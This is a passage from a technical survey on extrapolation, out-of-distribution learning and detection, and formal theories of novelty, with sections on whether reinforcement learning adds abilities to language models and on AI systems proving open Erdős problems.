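An obvious reply is that people who worried about extrapolation did not have the convex hull of the training data in mind. Yousefzadeh and Cao stress that an input outside the hull need not be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different source than the training data. The next photograph from the shelter camera will lie outside the hull of the old ones even though nothing about the camera has changed. Points inside the hull can also be stranger than points outside it. For example, if each person in a data set has one occupation, the hull contains someone who is 20% nurse, 50% farmer and 30% programmer.

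Suppose, for example, that a learner records the time of day as a point on a 24-hour dial and has a temperature reading for every second of the day but one. No point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. If extrapolation means predicting at a point that is not a weighted average of the training points, the learner extrapolates at the missing second, even though it has readings from one second before and one second after.

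The convex hull of the training data is still somewhat useful as a warning sign when inputs have few coordinates. Barbiero and colleagues think that predictions are generally harder outside the hull, although a point just outside it may be easier to predict than one in a large gap in the data inside it. Yousefzadeh and Cao want models to report how far outside the hull an input lies and in which features, so that a doctor could see, for example, that the training data included no comparable patients of the same age.

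Distance to the nearest training input seems closer to what people mean, but it requires a measure of distance, and the natural measures can mislead. For example, a picture of a handwritten 1 might have 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.2 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 5.6 and leaves it a 1, while adding a bar of 16 white pixels at the top moves it only 4 and can turn it into a 7. Density is no more reliable, since squaring the brightness values changed which shelter picture counted as unusual.

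Learned features should do better because training teaches the network which differences matter, but the network learns this from the same data whose limits are in question. If the training set has only bright dogs and dark cats, the network may learn little besides brightness and place a black dog among the cats. Another network that happened to learn shape would place the dog elsewhere.

Where the features suit the problem, distance from the training data can help indicate how well a model will generalise. Kangming Li and colleagues reported in 2025 on more than 700 tasks in materials science that seemed to require extrapolation, because the test materials had chemical elements or structural symmetries that were absent from the training data. Even simple models built from decision trees did well on most of the tasks. The researchers found that in most tasks the test materials lay in regions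 of feature space that the training data covered well. In the tasks with poor results, the test materials lay mainly outside those regions, and more data or longer training helped little and sometimes made results worse. Scores on benchmarks labelled OOD can thus overstate how far a model extrapolates, because people define what counts as a new kind of material, and a material with an element absent from the training data may still have many near neighbours in the model's feature space.

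### What the learner assumes about the function

Suppose a learner knows that f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 5. If f is a straight line, then f(x) = 2x + 1, and the learner knows its value at a thousand and at a billion. If f can be any function, the learner does not even know f(1.5). For every number c, the function

f(x) = 2x + 1 + c(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes through both points, and at 1.5 its value is 4 − c/4, which can be anything. The point 1.5 lies in the hull, close to both data points, and the distant points are no worse off than it is.

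Distance from the data starts to matter once the learner assumes that f changes slowly. If its slope is never steeper than 4, then f(1.5) lies between 3 and 5, while f(10) could be anything from −27 to 37. Uncertainty then grows with distance, as the common picture supposes. But if the learner instead assumes that f repeats every 24 hours, one complete day of data determines its value at any later time, even a century from now. Dividing the domain into a known interior and an unknown exterior therefore relies on an inductive assumption that f is smooth. This assumption is often a good one, which may be why people mistake it for a fact about the data.

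Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, build such assumptions into a definition. They start from a set of admissible worlds, each of which specifies a source of test cases and a source of training data. The learner gets n examples from the test source and m from another source. Let h(n) be the hypothesis it learns from the first set alone and h(n, m) the one it learns from both. R is a hypothesis's expected loss on the test source, and R* is the lowest possible loss. The set of worlds is strongly OOD learnable if some learner meets this condition in every admissible world: for all ε and δ above zero, there is an M such that whenever m is at least M,

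P(R(h(n, m)) − R* < ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

M may depend on ε and δ but not on the world. Weak OOD learnability requires only that the foreign data help, meaning that R(h(n, m)) is smaller than R(h(n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

Weak and strong learnability are equivalent when a learner's training and test data come from the same source, but Geisa and colleagues show that they are not equivalent when the sources differ. In a variation on Young's hidden bit, test inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each has a fixed label that the learner does not know. The learner has no examples from the test source (n = 0), and the other source always sends input 0 with its label. Before any data arrive, the learner guesses each label by tossing a coin and errs half the time. One example from the other source reveals the label of 0 and cuts the expected error to a quarter. Further examples do not help,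 as in Young's model, so the problem is weakly but not strongly learnable.

If the admissible worlds are only those in which both inputs have the same label, a single example determines both labels. Input 1 is as far from the training data as before, and only the assumption has changed. A problem is learnable if any learner succeeds, so learnability depends entirely on which worlds are admissible and not on the choice of learner. Foreign data provide no guarantees if every conceivable world is admissible.

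Looking at the new inputs does not remove this dependence. In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, as in PQ learning, but must answer every input. Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu and colleagues proved in 2010 that two natural assumptions are not enough for the learner to succeed. The assumptions are that the same function labels the training and test inputs, and that the two input distributions are similar, in the sense that the region where any two hypotheses in the class disagree has nearly the same probability under both.

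A learner can fail on test inputs that are very close to its training inputs. Suppose the training inputs are the even thousandths 0, 0.002, …, 0.998, the test inputs are the odd thousandths 0.001, 0.003, …, 0.999, and the hypotheses are thresholds. Every test input lies within a thousandth of a training input, and all but one lie inside the convex hull of the training inputs. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the shares of training and test inputs in any interval differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. All the training labels are positive, while the test labels are either all positive or all negative. In either case, a single function on the thousandths can produce both the training and test labels. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so any test prediction that is right in one is wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and at least one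 is 50% or more.

The missing assumption is that one hypothesis does well on both sources. Let λ be the smallest combined error of any hypothesis on the two sources, and let d be the largest difference in probability that the sources give to a region of disagreement. Then every hypothesis h satisfies

test error of h ≤ training error of h + d + λ,

where "training error" is the error on the whole training source. To see why, take the hypothesis with combined error λ. Wherever h errs on the test source, either this hypothesis errs too or the two disagree, and disagreements are at most d more common there than on the training source. In the example with negative test labels, λ is 100%, and the bound is empty.

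A small λ is not enough by itself either. If all the training inputs lie below 0.4 and are negative, and all the test inputs lie above 0.6, then a threshold at 0.5 and a threshold above 1 both fit the training data. Whichever threshold is true makes no mistakes on the training or test data, so λ is zero, but the learner cannot tell which one it is. The learner can estimate d from unlabelled inputs but, like a PQ learner, it cannot estimate λ.

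### New combinations and lengths

Language models are hard to test for extrapolation because nobody can easily search all their training data. One solution is to train a small model from scratch on artificial data. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues did this in 2025 with strings of letters and two operations. One operation shifted each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the other moved letters from one end of the string to the other. The models learned to write out the intermediate steps when they applied two operations in a row. On combinations they had been trained on, their output was always exactly right. When the researchers withheld one combination of familiar operations from training, accuracy on it fell almost to zero. Models trained on strings of one length also failed on shorter and longer ones.

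Someone who understood the two operations could apply them in any order to a string of any length. The training data fit that general rule, but they also fit narrower rules that work only for the practised combinations, just as the data in the cats and dogs example fit both colour and shape. These models evidently learned narrow rules. The experiment covers only small networks trained by one method, and further training on a small number of the new cases was enough to change which kind of rule they learned.

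A different training method produced the opposite result. Lifan Yuan and colleagues, also in 2025, taught a much larger language model a set of made-up string functions one at a time. They then had it practise combinations of two functions by reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the model's attempts and training makes the successful kind more likely. The model then solved combinations it had not practised, including combinations of more than two functions. Training the model to imitate correct solutions, using the same data, did not have this effect.

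### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

This result is part of a larger dispute about reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to improve language models at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, could already do.

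They measure this by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 15.5% to 45%, so the model is more useful. But if a problem counts as solved when any of 256 attempts succeeds, the base model scores about 96% and the trained model 50%, so by this measure the trained model can solve less.

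Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. Trained models solved more problems than base models with one or a few attempts at each, but fewer with many. On one set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models already assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training sharpens existing abilities and often narrows their range.

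In the same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues answered that the training had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems from several fields. It beat its starting model across a wide range of k, including on tasks where the starting model failed every attempt. The gain on logic puzzles was especially large, about 55 percentage points with one attempt.

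Both measurements are imperfect. A model can get credit for lucky guesses, which inflates base models' scores at large k. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, for example, random guessing finds the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Failing at 256 attempts also does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model with a 1.2% success rate will still fail 256 times in a row about one time in 20.

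The dispute is also partly about words. A language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, so strictly speaking no solution is beyond the base model. In practice, though, the model will almost never produce a solution with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each of which the model gets right 10% of the time. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 35%. Whether this counts as a new ability or as making an old solution likelier depends on how many attempts one allows. The findings of Yue and colleagues are good evidence that much reinforcement learning has stayed close to the base model, but those of Liu and of Yuan make it hard to argue that it must stay close.

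### Problems whose answers were in no corpus

A related claim is that language models can only return material that people have already written. Open problems in mathematics directly test this claim because, if they really are open, no text contains their solutions. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the many hundreds posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. But GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature.

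A clearer case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro helped to solve Erdős problem 281 with a proof that the mathematician Terence Tao judged "rather different" from earlier ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that a database of attempts put the success rate at only 1% to 2%. Tao warned that people share successes widely but seldom publish failures. Without a count of failures, nobody can tell whether a success reflects a capable system or a large number of attempts.

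*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used a list of problems fixed in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult, all of them open in August 2026. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access or human help, but it could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

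One of the two problems concerns networks of points and links. A network is two-colourable if two colours are enough to colour its points so that no link joins points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite networks in which every part with n points can be made two-colourable by removing at most f(n) links. They suspected that such a network could require infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows. Astra proved that if f grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. The other problem asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. For the set {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán showed that the number of primes grows at least like log n. Astra proved that it grows at least like √n.

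In further runs with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the three problems, which Erdős dated to 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists. As with the coloured networks, the conjecture in the literature was false, so repeating what mathematicians expected would have produced the wrong answer.

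These results refute the claim that such systems can only reproduce existing solutions, but they do not show that the solutions contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solvable by a small adjustment of known methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell whether this has happened. An earlier case shows how hard the distinction is to draw. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, Tao thought that the model's work on problem 1196 revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes, which describes random sequences of steps. Both subjects were already well known. If "known material" includes everything one can reach by combining known methods, it includes most human mathematics too.

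A proof also differs from the other unknowns in this section because the axioms already determine whether it exists, much as the rules of chess determined the moves that AlphaZero found. The difficulty is finding it. Lean can also check whether an attempted proof is correct, while a system that predicts the label of a strange photograph has no such check. Success on open problems is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will do on questions that its data leave undetermined.

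The score of two in 68 probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the solution relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised. The score also depends on the budget. Two of Astra's three later successes came in only one of three attempts, so a single run is weak evidence of what the model can solve with more runs.

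According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number solved by people or AI systems had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, with many of the solutions coming from one OpenAI release. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that this release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave to an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

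*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release within days. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, about 6% of the problems it had posed. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so most established or refuted general statements by argument. The most striking result excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread, from a wide strip, whereas earlier methods could exclude them from only a sliver of it. Its Lean statement is short and uses the standard definition, which leaves little room for error about what it proves. The manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

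It is less certain how the model reached these results than whether they are correct. OpenAI said that a single agent produced nearly all of them from a single prompt, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model. A correct proof shows that a solution exists outside the old literature, no matter who or what found it. For the claim about learners, it also matters how much of the work the model did alone, and only outsiders repeating that work can settle this.

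## Detecting inputs from an unseen source

Even a learner that labels unfamiliar inputs badly could be safe to use if it recognised them and withheld its answer. OOD detection is the task of recognising them. The learner is given samples from one source, which we call familiar, and must decide whether each test input came from that source or from any other, which we call foreign. An OOD detector has to judge each input without any examples from the foreign source, whereas a PQ learner can look at a batch of new inputs before it answers.

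### Why detection requires assumptions

A detector accepts an input if it classifies it as familiar and rejects it otherwise. If a share α of the test inputs is foreign, the detector's error is

(1 − α) · P(it rejects a familiar input) + α · P(it accepts a foreign input).

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend work they first published in 2022. They prove that no learner choosing from a set of at least two different detectors can succeed if the two sources and α may be anything. To succeed, the learner must approach the error of the best detector in the set, at a rate that holds for every pair of sources and every α.

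Overlap between the sources is enough to cause the failure. For example, the cattery's photographs of cats could just as well have come from the shelter. In the simplest case, both sources always send the same picture. The best detector accepts it if 10% of test inputs are foreign and rejects it if 90% are, and errs 10% of the time either way. The training data are identical at both rates, so a learner accepts the picture with the same probability q at both. Its error is 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q at the 10% rate and 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q at the 90% rate. These add up to 1, so the learner errs at least half the time at one or both rates.

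A learner that knew α could choose the better answer, but it would still make mistakes, because it couldn't tell from the picture which source had sent it. Fang and colleagues show that assuming the supports of the two sources don't overlap often doesn't help. For example, for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, detection under this assumption is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, and a learner could in principle memorise every picture that the familiar source sends. But there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee has no practical value.

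### A foreign point in a gap

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two standards. Detection is uniformly learnable if a number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every allowed pair of sources. It is non-uniformly learnable if a learner can succeed by deciding from the data when to stop sampling, provided that it eventually stops. They prove that even the weaker, non-uniform standard cannot be met if the learner knows only that the two sources' supports don't overlap.

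Their proof places a foreign input in a gap that the learner is unlikely to detect. Suppose the familiar source draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and the learner almost always stops within 1,000 samples. The proof removes an interval a millionth wide from the familiar source's range and moves its probability to the number 3. The foreign source always sends one number y inside this gap. The supports no longer touch, but 1,000 samples from the original source would miss the gap 99.9% of the time. The learner's data are therefore almost always the same whether or not the gap exists, and wherever it is. If the learner usually takes more samples, a narrower gap has the same effect.

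Suppose the learner accepts a share p of the interval on average, and y is equally likely to be anywhere. The learner then accepts y with probability about p and rejects familiar inputs with probability about 1 − p. If half the test inputs are foreign, its error is about p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is one half for every p. So for some y, the learner does essentially no better than a coin toss. Garov and Chaudhuri state a lower bound of α(1 − α), or 25% here. Their bound is weaker because they consider the two kinds of mistake under different sources, but it is enough to rule out learning.

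In each of these cases, a detector that rejects only the hidden point would be perfect, and the class of detectors that accept every number except one has VC dimension 1. The cases therefore refute a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension guarantees out-of-distribution detection, as it does PAC learning, when the class contains a perfect detector.

### What a learner can certify as familiar

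Detection becomes possible when the learner has more information about how the sources differ. Garov and Chaudhuri propose a cautious rule that accepts an input only if no foreign source that fits the assumptions and the samples could produce it.

For example, a learner receives the numbers 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 from the familiar source, under the assumption that the familiar and foreign supports are more than 0.05 apart. No foreign input can lie within 0.05 of a sample, so the learner can accept everything from 0.05 to 0.15 and from 0.35 to 0.55. It can't safely accept 0.25. The familiar source may send every number from 0 to 1, or it may send only these three numbers while the foreign source sends 0.25. Both possibilities fit the samples and the assumption.

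If the assumption is true, this rule never accepts a foreign input, but at first it rejects many familiar ones. If the familiar source is uniform between 0 and 1, the detector rejects 70% of familiar inputs with the three samples. More samples fix this. If the interval is divided into 20 cells of width 0.05, one sample in a cell is enough for the detector to accept every input in that cell. The probability that n samples miss at least one cell is at most 20 × 0.95ⁿ, which is below 5% for n = 117. With ten numbers per input, the cells need sides of 0.05/√10 to keep any two points in a cell within 0.05 of each other, and a cube of side 1 contains about 10¹⁸ such cells.

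Garov and Chaudhuri work out which assumptions are enough. In their results below, "bounded" means the learner knows a limit on the distance between any two familiar inputs. The two rows about convex supports apply to inputs with at least two coordinates.

| What the learner knows | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| The supports don't overlap | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance apart | Yes | If bounded |
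| No overlap, and one source's density changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | If bounded |
| No overlap, and the familiar support is convex | No | No |
| No overlap, a convex familiar support, and a familiar source that has a density | Yes | No, even if bounded |

If the familiar source has a density that can't change abruptly, the density must be low near places where it is zero. Few familiar inputs then lie close to foreign ones, so the learner can accept regions where it finds many samples. If the familiar support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the samples, so the learner can accept the hull. But if a source puts nearly all its probability on the edge of a disc, the hull misses almost all future inputs. Requiring a density rules this out because the edge has no area. Even with a density, new photographs, taken as full pictures, almost never lie in the hull, so a detector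 that accepted only the hull would reject nearly all of them.

A no-free-lunch theorem shows that a fixed sample size is enough only under further restrictions. Suppose two sources can divide 300 points between them in any way. A random 200 are familiar and the other 100 are foreign, and each source is equally likely to send any of its points. After 100 samples, at least 100 familiar points remain unseen, and the learner cannot tell them from the foreign ones. If it accepts all the unseen points, it accepts every foreign input, and if it rejects them all, it rejects at least half of the familiar inputs. In general, for any fixed sample size, some pair of sources gives the learner an expected error of at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. Infinitely many points spaced 0.1 apart along a line satisfy the 0.05 assumption however the sources divide them, so no fixed number of samples is enough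 without a bound.

A newer theorem starts from a hypothesis class instead of distances. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learning from only positive examples, which they note is closely related to OOD detection. Such a learner can accept the closure of its samples, which is the set of points accepted by every hypothesis that fits them. If the learner knows that the familiar region is an interval and sees the samples 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, it can accept everything from 0.1 to 0.5. This includes 0.25, which the distance assumption left open, but not 0.52, which that assumption certified.

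If the learner may return any set of inputs, learning from positive examples is possible exactly when the class of finite intersections of hypotheses has finite VC dimension. Intervals meet this condition because the intersection of overlapping intervals is also an interval. Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, are easy to learn from positive and negative examples together, but they don't meet the condition because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides. If points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so any unseen point could be the foreign one.

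Ben-David and colleagues settled the case in which the learner must return a hypothesis from the class. The class itself must have finite VC dimension and meet a new condition. For every tolerance η, there must be a number M such that, for any samples, the learner can list M hypotheses that fit them, and no point outside the closure belongs to more than a fraction η of those hypotheses. A learner that picks from the list at random will then rarely accept any particular foreign input.

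### What practical detectors measure

Many practical detectors rely on a classifier trained only on familiar data. Some use its uncertainty about the label. Others measure how far the input's features, the numbers the classifier computes from it, lie from those of the training inputs. Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen foreign input a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two foreign inputs score 2 and 4 and two familiar ones score 1 and 3, three of the four pairs are ordered correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75.

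In the 2025 paper with the mislabelled aeroplane example, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. They then tried to detect images of dogs by measuring how far their features in the network were from those of the training data, but the AUROC was only 0.537. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, because training had not required the network to tell them apart.

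Li and colleagues also tested how well the features of larger networks could separate familiar inputs from foreign ones at best. They trained a linear classifier on features from ImageNet networks, using labelled examples of both kinds of input, which an ordinary detector would not have. Even this "oracle" couldn't fully separate ImageNet pictures from the harder foreign sets. With a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on one such set was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it limits only linear classifiers, since a more flexible one might find differences in the same features.

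Irrelevant features also make feature-based detectors less accurate. When Li and colleagues used the foreign pictures to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of a common distance measure rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign set made the detector worse on others, and this selection is impossible without knowing what the foreign inputs will look like.

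Label uncertainty can be high for familiar inputs and low for foreign ones, as it was for the aeroplane. Classifiers are often unsure how to label familiar ImageNet pictures that contain several kinds of object, and uncertainty separated these from foreign pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, uncertainty-based detectors accepted over 60% of foreign ones on average across 14 networks.

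Training the network on examples of a foreign class helps only if later foreign inputs resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

They conclude that these detectors measure label uncertainty or feature distance, neither of which is the probability that an input is foreign. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

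P(foreign | x) = α p_out(x) / (α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p_in(x)),

where p_in and p_out are the densities of the two sources. Familiar data alone carry no information about p_out unless the learner assumes some connection between the sources.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves a related limit for detectors that reduce each input to a single score. If different inputs can share a score, some unseen sources will generally produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar one. For example, scrambling the pixels in each of the shelter's photographs doesn't change its average brightness, so a detector that uses only average brightness flags scrambled photographs exactly as often as ordinary ones.

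Defenders of these methods can reply that a detector need not work for every conceivable foreign source. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that practical methods do reasonably well on benchmarks, and suggest that real data may have favourable properties that worst-case theorems do not account for. Fang and colleagues prove positive results for cases where foreign images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, and offer their theory as support for several popular methods. Li and colleagues themselves found that extensive training on many classes generally improves detection.

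This is a good defence of using a detector when there is reason to expect foreign inputs to look clearly different in the features it uses, but it doesn't establish that the score measures where an input came from. The experiment with dogs shows how that expectation can fail without any sign of trouble in the training data.

### Why low density does not define the foreign

Another approach is to model the density of the familiar source and flag inputs with low density. But recording the square of the brightness changed which of the shelter's pictures had low density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this problem is general and remains even when the learner knows the density exactly.

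If an invertible function f replaces each number x with z = f(x), the density changes according to

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

Density falls where f stretches the scale and rises where f compresses it. With several coordinates, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces f′.

Suppose 90% of a camera's pictures have brightness spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other 10% between 0.5 and 1. The density is 1.8 for dark pictures and 0.2 for bright ones. If the scale is changed so that the dark half runs from 0 to 0.9 and the bright half from 0.9 to 1, both densities become 1. If the dark half instead runs from 0 to 0.95, the density is about 0.95 for dark pictures and 2 for bright ones. A rule that flags low-density pictures would flag the bright ones on the first scale and the dark ones on the third, and it couldn't tell them apart on the second. The pictures are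 the same on all three scales, and 10% of them are bright.

Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density constant in any number of dimensions. Other changes can give each point any chosen density, and so reverse the ranking of points by density. They argue that, with unlimited data, whether an object is flagged shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent descriptions the learner receives, but it does under a rule that flags low-density points.

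Density can be misleading even in standard coordinates. An input made of 100 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 typically lies about 10 units from the origin. The density at the origin is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher than at a typical input, yet the source almost never produces anything close to the origin. One remedy is to accept only inputs whose log-density is close to the average. However, this test also depends on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates can make the density constant, and the test then accepts every input.

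Knowing the familiar density exactly doesn't guarantee the best detector. Li and colleagues consider a familiar source with a normal distribution around 0 and a foreign one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. Flagging inputs with low density under the true familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the familiar mean far below zero gives 0.92, because it assigns lower density to larger numbers. If the foreign source were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.08 while the correct model's would stay at 0.86, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the foreign source.

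### Definite origins that the learner may not recognise

An input's source is a definite fact about its history and doesn't depend on the learner or the coordinates. But if the shelter and the cattery can both send a picture, the picture alone doesn't determine its source. The probability that it is foreign depends on both sources and on α.

If the supports don't overlap, each picture that either source can send belongs to exactly one of them, and this stays true under a continuous, invertible change of coordinates. But the hidden point shows that non-overlapping supports aren't enough for learning, and the extra assumptions in Garov and Chaudhuri's results depend on the coordinates. Stretching a scale changes both the distance between two supports and how fast a density varies, and bending the coordinates can make a convex region non-convex. Once the coordinates and assumptions are fixed,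 whether detection is learnable doesn't depend on the choice of learner, but there must still be a reason to believe that the assumptions hold in those coordinates.

Familiar samples alone can't establish that the familiar and foreign sources have well-separated supports. A learner that has seen 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 can certify 0.42 as familiar only if the supports are more than 0.05 apart, and it couldn't detect a foreign source at a distance of 0.01 from any number of familiar samples. Even if the supports are that far apart, rejecting 0.25 doesn't establish that it is foreign.

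Observing unlabelled test inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that adjust themselves as test inputs arrive. It compares a case in which the familiar source has drifted with one in which foreign inputs have entered the stream, where the unlabelled inputs look the same in both. A detector that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most r in the first case must miss some foreign inputs in the second. In the worst case, it keeps at most a fraction

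r / (α + r(1 − α))

of its full detection power. For r = 5% and α = 10%, this is about 34%. To do better while keeping the guarantee, the detector needs labels or an assumption that separates drift from foreign inputs.

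## Novelty, and the chance of meeting something new

An input's novelty, unlike its source, depends on which learner receives it, so the same photograph can be new to one learner and familiar to another. Some definitions compare an observation with the learner's past observations and others compare it with the learner's hypotheses, and an observation can be novel under one kind of definition but not the other.

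### New in the world, in the data or to the learner

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate the world, the observations that reach the learner, and the learner's internal states. A perceptual operator, such as a camera, turns a state of the world into an observation. The framework includes a record E of every world state the learner has encountered, whether or not the learner remembers it. It also includes a function D that measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task. A state v is a world novelty if

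D(w, v) > δ for every w in E,

where δ is a threshold. An observation novelty meets the same condition with a function that compares only what the perceptual operator passes on. An agent novelty is an observation that the learner can't match to any of its ordinary internal states, or that it assigns to a special state meaning "new".

The main example is CartPole, a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program observes only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. If the simulation contained a second cart that the program couldn't observe and that never affected the first, a change in the second cart would be new in the world but wouldn't change anything the program observes.

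| Case | World | Observations | Learner | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unobserved cart changes | New | Not new | Not new | Imperceptible |
| A transmission fault garbles a familiar scene, and the program flags it | Not new | New | New | Faux |
| The shelter's classifier calls an aeroplane a dog | New | New | Not new | Ignored |
| The classifier flags the aeroplane as new | New | New | New | Unanimous |

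A novelty does not always make the task harder. In tests on CartPole, a program that kept assuming the original gravity did just as well under a range of new values. A sideways force on the cart hurt its performance, because the force changed which way the program should push.

Choosing D and δ settles whether a state is new, but Boult and colleagues note that any task has infinitely many such theories of novelty. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) applies the framework to handwriting, where new characters, writers and backgrounds can all be world novelties. A familiar sentence in an unfamiliar writer's handwriting is new if the task is to identify the writer, but not if it is to transcribe the words. In general, only an outside judge with access to both E and D can tell that a world state is new.

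### When no hypothesis survives

Prijatelj and colleagues merge the three spaces into one general space. On their account, a learner has met something new when its observations falsify every hypothesis in its set.

Suppose a learner has three hypotheses about an endless sequence: 000000…, 010101… and 00110011…. It then observes 0, 1, 0, 0. The first bit fits all three hypotheses, the second leaves only 010101…, the third also fits that hypothesis, and the fourth rules it out. The last bit is new because no remaining hypothesis allows a zero there, even though the learner has already seen two zeros. This is another case of an empty version space, here for sequences.

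With deterministic hypotheses like these, novelty is exact, and a learner can often establish it quickly. Suppose a learner has stored 1,000 random strings of a million bits each, and another random string arrives. The probability that any stored string matches its first 20 bits is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, so the learner will almost always know within 20 bits that the string is new.

The line between known and unknown is no longer exact when hypotheses give every outcome some probability. Suppose the learner's only hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Every sequence of tosses is possible under this hypothesis, so none can falsify it. The learner can still reject the hypothesis when the number of heads is improbably low. In ten tosses, the probability of six or fewer heads is 1.3%, and that of five or fewer is 0.16%. Five heads therefore count as novel with a cutoff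 of 1%, but six count only with a higher cutoff, such as 2%.

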